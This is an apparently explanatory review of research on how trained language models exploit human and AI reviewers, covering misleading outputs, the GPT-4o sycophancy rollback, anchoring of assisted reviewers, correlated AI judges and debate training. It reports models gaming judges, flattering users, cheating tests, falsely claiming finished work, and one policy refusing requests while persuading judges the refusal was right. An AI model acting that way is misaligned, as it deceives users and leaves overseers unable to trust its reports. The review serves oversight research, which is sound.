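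The reward used two easy tests, the reviewers' own tests were also easy, and a program that passed one set often passed the other. The policy therefore didn't need any representation of its reviewers to produce errors they missed.

In the reading task, the starting policy might defend one option at the start of an argument and the other by the end. The trained policy argued consistently for its wrong choice, and its invented evidence was more believable. One reviewer wrote of an answer with made-up figures, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

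#### A disputed result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the training code and argue that faults in the setup produced much of the effect. In the reading task, the code cut each story down to a few hundred tokens before the policy saw it. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that between 86% and 89% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer, so the policy usually had no way to find the right answer. The reward models were given none of the story, so they had no basis for scoring correct answers higher. When they reran the original code, the trained policy picked the same letter about 98% of the time.

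They then repeated the experiment with the general reward, but gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. This required a newer language model that could read longer texts, and they also asked the policy to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains most of the difference in what the policy learned, but the original decline in accuracy also depended on the older model or the prompt.

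The programming experiment has milder problems. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which might favor dense, hard-to-read programs. Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the programming result. They did not rerun that experiment or repeat any of the human reviews.

Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that they hid the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text. The critics object that the original paper mentions neither choice, although it presents its training as standard practice.

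The human measurements still hold despite this dispute. People did accept the trained policies' wrong outputs more often, and nobody has explained away the programming result. For the reading task, however, the claim that ordinary training has this effect is now much weaker. That experiment shows what a policy learns when it cannot reach the right answer and the reward favors a good argument anyway. The same could happen on problems that are too hard for the policy and too long for its reviewers to check, where the partial-observability theorems of Lang and colleagues would predict something similar.

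Nobody measured how convincing the corrected run's remaining wrong answers were, so its errors may still have become concentrated where reviewers miss them. If reviewers' false-acceptance rate had again risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, accepted wrong answers would have fallen from about 24% of all answers (51% × 46.7%) to about 20% (28% × 70.2%), even though reviewers would have missed a much larger share of the errors. For the original experiment, the same calculation gives an increase from about 22% to 35%.

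### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because of a related failure. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the updated model praised almost any idea a user proposed, including harmful ones. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to tell people what they want to hear. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

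The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said its changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that offline evaluations of a model update generally looked good, as did A/B tests in which a small number of users tried it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy either. OpenAI launched the update and later added an evaluation that did.

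The A/B tests were weak confirmation because, like the new reward, they largely measured whether users liked the answers. A model that earns approval by flattering people should do well on both. The expert testers judged the model differently and noticed that something seemed wrong, but they had no number to set against the favorable results.

The comparison with hired reviewers is limited because users rate answers to their own questions and may enjoy the praise, whereas a reviewer's job is to find faults. Chandna and colleagues make the same distinction. They accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading behavior in deployed systems, but doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how strong the incentive is with hired reviewers.

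### How an assistant redirects attention

An assistant could have helped in both cases, for instance by looking up an invented quotation or pointing out flattery. But it would also have changed how people reviewed. Reviewers who are given a list of possible flaws check the listed places and have less time for everything else. An overall verdict gives reviewers a starting point, and people often adjust too little from one even when they have reason to adjust more, a bias psychologists call anchoring.

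Two other biases can strengthen the effect. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to contrary evidence. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) looked for both biases in people checking a language model's answers.

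Recchia and colleagues began by reanalyzing a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. On a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to correct answers and 5.6 in those that led to wrong ones. They did best when they sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the pattern is only suggestive. The pattern did not appear in a second task about long stories, where participants had too little time to read the text and could seldom have known the answer themselves.

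A team of a person and a model can do well without catching any of the model's errors. Suppose the person knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions, and the model is right on 70% of questions whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers those 50 and accepts the model's answers to the rest, the team gets 85 right, compared with 70 for the model alone. All 15 mistakes are model errors that the person accepted without checking. The person also contributes less as models improve and start to answer questions that few people can.

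#### Two experiments with research and advice

In a first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered hard two-choice questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but the people using it were right only 69%. A second group also read model-written arguments for both options and reached 73%, not significantly different from the model's 75%.

The main experiment let participants do much more checking. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated the probability that each option was correct. They then read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that its answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a second estimate. After about 20 minutes of online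 research, they gave a third. Half of them also received six suggestions from GPT-4 for checking its answer.

The suggestions did not help. People with them answered 73% of questions correctly and people without them 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who copied GPT-4 every time would have scored 75%. In the first of two recruitment waves, the group with suggestions did significantly worse, but this did not happen in the second.

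Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after reading them, and on average more confident again after doing their own research. The research still had some value, since confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

One reason, judging by participants' explanations, may be that several treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the model's answer. One wrote that they had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and concluded that it must be correct. This inference was often unreasonable because the search was unlikely to turn up a mistake. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for GPT-4's wrong answers would lead a non-expert toward the right one, and only 55% even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority.

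This may not be confirmation bias. Every participant saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research, so the experiment cannot show what they would have concluded from the same research without seeing it. For some questions, the wrong option may have been easier to support with a quick search. The participants were also not experts, and Recchia and colleagues note that the bias might be weaker when the work is easier to evaluate. Their experiment included a human reviewer and an assistant but did not train a policy, and the same model wrote both the answers and the advice on checking them.

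#### Planted errors in an assistant's scores

Experts who form an opinion before seeing the assistant's may be harder to mislead. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated 12 educational videos on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first rated each video alone, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own ratings.

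The researchers had replaced some of the AI scores with wrong ones at least two points away from the original on a five-point scale. After they discarded unclear cases, 26 planted errors remained. Participants knew that the assistant could be wrong but did not know about the planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and with 10% of the scores that were about right. They noticed 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

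Participants who noticed an error usually did not change their rating. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI score was a planted error and 17% where it was about right. They had already rated the videos, so keeping their earlier rating was often a sensible response to a bad suggestion, but a reviewer who sees the assistant's verdict first has no earlier rating to keep.

The assistant also helped the experts. When the researchers left its scores unaltered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw its comments. In one video about cell division, the narrator placed DNA replication at the wrong stage. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the assistant flagged the mistake.

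The size of the benefit is uncertain, partly because the researcher who set the reference scores had seen the AI's comments. When the reference scores were based only on the experts' first ratings, the improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points. No group rated the videos twice without AI help, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The experts also agreed with one another more after seeing the assistant's scores. Dong and colleagues take this as further evidence that the assistant helped, but anchoring on the same scores would have a similar effect.

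The planted errors were in the assistant's scores, not the videos, so the 44% measures how often experts reject bad advice rather than how often they find a flaw the assistant failed to mention. The nine overly generous scores come closest to that second situation, because the assistant was approving work that deserved criticism. Participants disagreed with 51% of these scores, after first watching and rating the videos themselves.

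### When the assistant flags nothing

If reviewers look less carefully at work the assistant has not criticized, training will even more strongly favor flaws that the assistant rarely flags. This is an inference from the two kinds of experiment above. Wen and colleagues trained policies but gave their reviewers no assistance, while Recchia and colleagues and Dong and colleagues studied assisted reviewers without training a policy.

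To see how large the effect might be, let f be the probability that the assistant flags a certain flaw, c the probability that the human rejects the answer after a flag, and h the probability that the human notices the flaw without one. The team then accepts an answer with this flaw at the rate

f · (1 − c) + (1 − f) · (1 − h).

The values in the table are invented. A person working alone notices 40% of flaws of either kind. When the assistant flags a flawed answer, the person rejects it 90% of the time. In the last row, the person notices only 20% of the flaws that the assistant does not flag, because the lack of a flag reassures them.

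| Share of flawed answers accepted | Flaw usually flagged (f = 0.9) | Flaw rarely flagged (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60% | 60% |
| Assistant, human as careful as before | 15% | 55% |
| Assistant, human less careful without a flag | 17% | 73% |

With these numbers, reviewers with an assistant catch many more flaws of the first kind than reviewers without one, but fewer of the second. The break-even point is a flag rate of about 29%. Below that, reviewers miss more flaws by paying less attention than they catch through the assistant's occasional flags.

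Most of the concentration would occur even if people stayed careful. One round of selection multiplies the ratio of rarely flagged to usually flagged flaws by 3.7 in the second row and by 4.3 in the third. Reduced attention alone does not make the rarely flagged flaws more common relative to correct work. A team that accepts 95% of correct answers and 73% of answers with rarely flagged flaws still removes those flaws, but more slowly than an unaided reviewer would.

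The assumption about attention could also be wrong. A reviewer who trusts the assistant to catch routine mistakes might use the time saved to look for unusual ones, which would raise h. The contractors who worked with CriticGPT deleted its comments more often than they added their own. That gives little sign of extra searching, but it does not show that they searched less than they would have alone.

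A direct test would give two groups of people the same flawed answers. One group would have no assistant, and the other would have an assistant with its comments on one known flaw removed. If the second group found that flaw less often, the missing comments would have made them pay less attention to it. To find out whether a policy exploits this effect, researchers would also need to compare training with and without assistance, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive.

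### Review of automated safety research

Missed errors could be especially harmful when the work under review is AI safety research. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider plans to hand more and more of this research to AI agents, with each generation helping to assess whether the next is safe to deploy. They argue that such a program could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

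Bowkis and colleagues start with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a model's behavior outside the laboratory. They argue that if developers train agents on human feedback for such tasks, the agents' errors will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that further training could make these errors harder to spot.

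An AI agent might make a mistake that no human researcher would think to check for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. It might also rely on arguments that people cannot follow, or produce more work than they have time to review. Several papers that are individually sound could still add up to a wrong conclusion. If ten papers find a new model safe but all depend on the same doubtful assumption, a reader who treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident.

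The claim that errors concentrate where reviewers do not see them is the best supported part of the argument, because selection alone can produce this concentration. Unfamiliar mistakes fit the same pattern, since training tends to remove those that are obvious once someone looks at them but can leave those that nobody thinks to look for.

The claim that errors become harder to spot as training continues has less support. Wen and colleagues found this in their programming task, but only in a single training run whose reward was built to resemble quick human checks. In Zhang's experiment with weak automatic tests, the rate of rewarded failures did not grow during training. Both studies used small models and short programs, so they provide little evidence about agents that spend days on a research project.

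Bowkis and colleagues also cite failures in recent models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. These figures show that capable models often misrepresent their work when they cannot do it. They are weaker evidence about hidden errors, because the developers found these failures, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

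Their comparison with human research is harder to assess. People also write papers to persuade reviewers, and whole fields have held on to mistaken ideas. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible medium called the aether. Bowkis and colleagues think that training optimizes agents for approval more strongly than a career in research optimizes people, which is plausible, but they don't measure it. They cautiously conclude that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than comparable human research.

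The harm these errors cause depends largely on whether later work exposes them in time. Physics recovered from the aether theory after experiments eventually ruled it out. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research cannot count on a similar recovery, because a wrong assessment might lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. The argument is weaker for systems that cannot yet do serious harm, because developers can deploy them and learn from what goes wrong. It is stronger if more capable systems fail in ways earlier ones did not.

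Bowkis and colleagues discuss giving reviewers better help, among other remedies. Splitting a difficult judgment into smaller questions might let people answer more reliably, but some of those questions would still require the kind of judgment people get wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues propose testing review methods on problems that experts can settle but non-experts find hard. They also suggest prompting one agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and having a second team look for them with AI assistance. But errors hidden on request may differ from errors that training leaves behind. Wen and colleagues tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect incorrect programs. It worked well on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on the model they had trained for approval.

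## Training against AI judges and the errors that several judges accept

An AI judge can score every answer in a long training run, which human reviewers cannot do. Researchers can therefore optimize a policy heavily against the judge they want to study, using problems with known answers, and then check whether judges not used in training also accept the policy's wrong answers. If they do, the policy has learned to make errors that several judges miss. These experiments involve a trained policy and one or more AI judges, but no human reviewer or review assistant.

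### Self-play on school mathematics

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied self-play, in which a single language model writes answers, grades them and learns from its own grades. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems with whole-number answers. In each of two cycles, the small model Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and graded them without seeing the correct answer. When it accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, preference optimization trained it to favor the accepted one.

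Zhou measured true accuracy by comparing the policy's final number with the dataset's answer, and kept this check out of the prompts and the reward. On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy went from 21% to 20%.

Since the policy and the judge were the same model, the judge might have become more lenient during training. Zhou ruled this out by having the original, untrained model grade answers to 128 of the test questions. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the share rose from 44% to 93%. In a control experiment, Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy then changed by less than one percentage point, so preference optimization alone does not explain the inflated pass rate.

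The control also helps explain why accuracy stayed flat. To keep accuracy low, Zhou had the policy answer in a short fixed format with its reasoning mode off. Even the answer-key reward raised accuracy by only three points, so the policy had little room to become more accurate, though it could still become much more convincing. Under Rad and colleagues' model, training against this judge should eventually have raised accuracy, because the judge initially accepted 96% of correct answers and only 65% of wrong ones. Two short cycles on questions the policy could rarely solve may not have been enough.

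On the full test set, errors became more concentrated where the policy's own judge missed them, with the share of wrong answers it accepted rising from 65% to 91%. Since the number of wrong answers hardly changed, accepted errors also grew from about 51% of all answers to about 72%. Zhou describes the later errors as shorter on average and cleanly structured, but with wrong arithmetic.

### Errors that other judges accept too

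A policy that had only learned its own judge's quirks should not fool other judges. Zhou gave the same answers to larger Qwen models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

| Share of wrong answers accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
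| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the most conservative of three training runs. Averaged over all three, the last row rises from 44% to 65%.

In 255 cases, all three judge families accepted the trained policy's wrong answer but had not all accepted its earlier answer. In 117 of these, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer. A trick that worked on only one judge would not produce this change, so the policy must have changed something that all three judges respond to. This looks like conversion, but Zhou does not report whether the untrained policy sometimes gave the same convincing answers. If it did, training may only have selected them.

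The three judges already tended to accept the same wrong answers before training. All three accepted 44% of the original wrong answers, whereas they would have jointly accepted 0.65 × 0.48 × 0.76, or 24%, if their mistakes had been independent. After training, they jointly accepted 55%, and the same calculation gives 47%, so most of the joint acceptance comes from how often each judge errs on its own. Requiring all three to agree was then hardly stricter than asking Llama alone, which accepted 57%.

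Zhou then trained the policy with a reward for answers that all three judges accepted. On the set of 128 questions, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while true accuracy did not change. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in this reward, accepted 56% of the wrong answers before training and 85% after. This rise is larger than the one in the table, but the two results come from different sets of questions. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same model family as the policy and one of the three judges, so it is not an unrelated reviewer.

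### Why adding judges may not help

Zhou explains these results with a simple model. Every wrong answer has some degree of plausibility, s, and judge i accepts it with probability qᵢ(s), which never falls as s rises. For a given s, the judges decide independently. The share of wrong answers that all of them accept is then

E[ q₁(s) · q₂(s) · q₃(s) ] ≥ E[ q₁(s) ] · E[ q₂(s) ] · E[ q₃(s) ],

where E is the average over wrong answers. The right-hand side is what independent mistakes would give.

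Suppose half the wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. If their errors were independent, all three would accept a given wrong answer 12.5% of the time, but here they do so 36.5% of the time. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, that rises to 73%.

Requiring all three judges to agree also increases the advantage of plausible errors over implausible ones. In this example, a single judge accepts plausible errors 9 times as often as implausible ones, while the three together accept them 729 times as often. That could be why training against all three judges fooled the held-out judge so badly. Requiring agreement also favors correct answers over plausible errors more strongly, but this helps only if the policy can find correct answers. If each judge accepts 95% of correct answers,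 all three accept 86% of them, compared with 73% of plausible errors.

Zhou proves a similar result for every monotone rule for combining judges' votes, meaning any rule under which an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection. Majority voting and averaging are both monotone. As plausibility rises, each judge becomes more likely to accept, which makes the combined verdict more likely to be an acceptance. The combined verdict is almost certain to be an acceptance when every judge is almost certain to accept.

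The proof's last step is nearly true by definition. The important assumption is that one shared signal drives all the verdicts. A judge that added up the numbers itself would reject a plausible answer with a wrong sum, and so would any rule that required its agreement. In the run shown in the table, Llama still rejected 43% of the wrong answers, so training had not reached the point where every judge accepts everything. Combining these judges failed in Zhou's experiments, but the proof cannot show that every group of AI judges shares so much of its judgment.

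Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze numerical scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. They split each judge's error into a part c that all judges share and a part u that is the judge's own. If these parts are independent of one another, averaging the scores of J judges gives an error with variance

Var(c) + Var(u) / J.

Adding judges reduces only the second term. Disagreement among the judges reflects only u, so they can agree closely and still all make the same error. Afrin and Shihab prove that c cannot be determined from the scores alone, because the scores would be identical if every answer were better by some amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount. Finding the shared error requires an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

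They also bound how much a developer can overestimate an answer chosen from K candidates for having the highest average score. If extreme errors are rare enough, the expected overestimate is at most √(2v · log K), apart from a constant offset, where v limits the spread of the averaged error. This bound grows slowly with K, but adding judges cannot reduce v below the part that comes from c.

The value of an extra judge depends on the average correlation ρ between the judges' errors. By Afrin and Shihab's formula, J judges are worth

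J / [ 1 + (J − 1)·ρ ]

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.2. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. No policy had trained against these judges, so the overlap did not come from optimization.

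### A small gap can hide concentrated errors

Zhou's main measure is the gap between the share of answers that the judge accepts and the share that are correct. Let A be the policy's accuracy, F the judge's false-acceptance rate and M the share of correct answers it rejects. Then

gap = (1 − A)·F − A·M ≤ 1 − A.

The judge cannot wrongly accept more answers than the policy gets wrong, which limits the gap between the share of answers it accepts and the share that are correct. In the main experiment, the limit based on the policy's initial accuracy was 79 points, and the gap reached 73.5. When Zhou let a policy reason at length before answering, its accuracy was 84%, the limit was 16 points and the gap was 9. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, accuracy was 89% and the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct.

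Zhou concludes that accurate policies leave little to exploit. This is true of the gap, but the gap does not measure how concentrated the remaining errors are in blind spots. In the experiment with longer reasoning, the judge accepted 54% of the policy's remaining errors. In the earlier worked example, 97% of the remaining flaws are in the joint blind spot after two rounds, but the gap is only about 2 points, so a developer who monitored only the gap would see almost nothing wrong.

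### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself, and to reject the answer if uncertain, did not help much. It still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-acceptance rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. The judge's own answers were correct 97% of the time. The test included only about 90 wrong answers, so 1.2% is roughly one accepted error.

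A judge whose answer does not depend on the policy's can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. This gives an upper limit:

false-acceptance rate ≤ 1 − (judge's accuracy on the questions the policy got wrong).

Zhou puts this limit at 7% for Qwen3-4B, far below the 71.9% rate. Zhou concludes that seeing the policy's answer anchored the judge, as an early suggestion can anchor a person.

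Some of the improvement may come from doing the calculation. The scoring judge was limited to 256 tokens and could return only its scores and an explanation. In a later experiment with a Gemma policy, the model that solved the problems independently had up to 2,048 tokens and its reasoning mode on. A scoring judge with the same token limit and reasoning mode might have caught more errors without committing to an answer first.

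The method also worked as a training reward. Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The new reward thus prevented the rise in convincing errors, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same.

Requiring a judge to commit to its own solution first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. Zhou tested this on programming tasks, using judges to pick the best of 16 programs for each task. The requirement widened the gap from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge and narrowed it from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. A 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 8-billion one. Even the capable judges still accepted many incorrect programs.

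A judge can also accept a wrong answer because it makes the same mistake as the policy. If a judge solves 70% of the problems that the policy gets wrong, the limit allows it to accept up to 30% of the policy's errors. The share it actually accepts depends on how often the two make the same mistake, and training rewards the policy for reproducing the judge's mistakes. Zhou found almost no false acceptances on school mathematics, where the judge solved 93% of the problems, but harder tasks leave more room for them.

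Open-ended work poses a more basic problem, because two good essays or research plans can differ. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to grading criteria or executable tests before it sees the answer, but leaves this to future work.

### How general are these results?

Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three of five runs, the pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% with no significant change in accuracy. The pass rate did not rise in the other two. Chance can therefore determine whether the same training method exploits the judge's blind spot. Answers became longer in the three affected runs, but the convincing errors in the Qwen experiment became shorter. Length would therefore be a poor warning sign.

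Similar overlaps appeared when the policy could reason freely. On programming tasks, before any training, two Qwen judges and a Gemma judge all accepted the same 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate that independent mistakes would produce. Selecting the program that the judge rated highest out of 16 widened the gap from 20 to 59 points, while the share that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Because this test involved selection without training, it cannot show whether a policy would learn to write more wrong programs that judges accept.

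In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) had small policies write worked solutions to GSM8K problems. Judges accepted more answers while accuracy stayed flat or fell, though the errors only partly fooled a judge from another family.

Errors that a judge rewards do not always spread to new questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". On the training questions, the judge a policy was trained against accepted that policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, because the policy had memorized each rewarded mistake separately. Preferences about the form of an answer did spread. Training with a grader that rewarded long answers led to longer answers on new questions in all eight runs. This may be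 why Zhou's policy could fool judges on questions it had never seen, since a tidy, confident calculation can accompany any wrong number.

Yue and Vance also found the opposite error, in which their judges often rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Empire. The training questions included twelve such capitals that the policy could already name. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of them, and two policies trained on its verdicts then refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they could name before. The judges came from different developers but shared this error, so voting did not correct it. Overall accuracy and the rate of "I don't know" answers did not reveal the problem.

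### Judges of open-ended work

When there is no answer key, researchers usually check a trained policy with a stronger judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions. The training judge graded each answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured how often three leading models from different companies all rejected the credit the policy had newly earned on individual criteria.

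With a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The policy here exploited errors that other judges could detect, so shared blind spots seem less inevitable than they do in Zhou's results. But the measure counts only credit that all three models reject, so it misses errors they share.

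Another comparison suggests that such errors existed. Strong models using the rubric preferred answers from the policy trained with the stronger judge, but without the rubric they preferred the original policy's answers. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate and less concise. Even capable judges can all miss the same errors if they follow a checklist that doesn't cover them.

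Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a policy that was trained against a smaller judge and also fooled a stronger one. The stronger judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which they used as the standard of quality. They trained the smaller judges to imitate its scores on a wide range of requests. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first.

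Policies trained against non-reasoning judges earned nearly perfect scores from those judges, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline. Policies trained against reasoning judges kept improving by both measures. The two kinds of judge had looked similar on a fixed test, where the best non-reasoning judge scored 88 out of 100 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b and the best reasoning judge scored 89.

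The researchers then read more than 100 answers from one of the successful policies. It had learned to decline each request and add text meant to convince a judge that declining was correct. They revised gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn against this pattern, but it still gave the answers high scores. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, also preferred this policy's answers to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark.

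The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, and policies trained against reasoning judges that had not did not fool gpt-oss-120b. The training judges may therefore have inherited its weaknesses, but that does not explain why GPT-4.1 was also fooled. Two other policies in the study scored much lower on the benchmark, so the strategy did not emerge equally in all policies.

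### Putting a person back in the loop

Any person who read those refusals would probably reject them at once, as Liu and colleagues did. People would probably also reject the empty answers in *Checking the Checkers*, where half the training runs against one judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. AI judges share a blind spot for these flaws that people do not have. The flaws would survive only if nobody read the answers, which could happen in an arrangement like the one Jain and colleagues tested, where people see only the cases the AI is unsure about.

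The errors Zhou found are a more realistic threat to a human reviewer. Someone who skims a tidy solution could easily miss a wrong sum, and Wen and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong programs after the model was trained. But Zhou did not show the answers to people, so nobody knows how many of the errors that fooled all three judges would fool a person, with or without an AI assistant.

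A review team of a person and an AI assistant that accepts only answers both approve uses a monotone rule, so it has the same weakness as a group of AI judges if both respond mainly to how plausible an answer looks. The person can base their verdict on something else by running the program or looking up a source. Seeing the assistant's favorable assessment first works against this, because it links the two verdicts even more closely than in Zhou's model.

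Reviewers could also commit to an answer before seeing the policy's, much as the teachers in Dong and colleagues' study rated each video before seeing the AI's scores. But this would help less on work that reviewers find hard. If a reviewer could solve only 30% of the problems that the policy gets wrong, up to 70% of its errors could get through under Zhou's limit.

A direct experiment may be more practical than McAleese and colleagues feared, at least on simple tasks. Zhou's two training cycles used only 1,024 graded answers. People working with an assistant could grade that many, and a hidden answer key would then show which errors both the people and the assistant had missed.

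## Whether a trained critic removes blind spots or moves them

A policy can learn to exploit a fixed judge because the judge's weaknesses stay the same during training. One proposed remedy is to train the review assistant too, rewarding it for finding faults in the policy's answers. The assistant then acts as a critic, an AI model that argues against an answer before a judge or a person decides. If the policy starts making a new kind of mistake, a trained critic has an incentive to find it. But the critic earns its reward by persuading the judge, so it can also exploit the judge's weaknesses.

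### Debate as a training method

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI agents to play a zero-sum debate game. Two agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The hope is that when an opponent points out a flaw, people can recognize it even if they would not have found it themselves.

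In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model to debate questions about stories from QuALITY, the dataset that Wen and colleagues also used. One copy of the model defended the right answer and another defended the most tempting wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained to imitate human verdicts, could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. After debate training, the judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher. When they instead trained the model to persuade the judge without an opponent, the judge did not become more accurate as the model became more persuasive.

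Arnesen and colleagues told each copy which answer to defend, so the model never learned to choose better answers. The judge also relied on the debaters for evidence, and their quotations are less useful to a reviewer who can read the whole story.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

Google DeepMind tested debate on a policy that writes its own answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a judge's errors, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

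The policy first writes a solution. The same neural network, now instructed to act as the critic, then writes a short critique. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, serves as the judge. It reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If r is the share of votes for "correct", the policy receives a reward of r for the solution and 1 − r for the critique. The judge stays frozen, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

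For comparison, they also trained policies on the judge's votes without a critic, and one policy directly on the correct answers.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training on the judge's votes and training on the correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, but with a critic it leveled off near its peak. This stability matters more than the two-point gain. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that stays near its peak is much safer to use.

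The figures combine three runs without a critic, four runs with one under slightly different settings, and a single run on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent.

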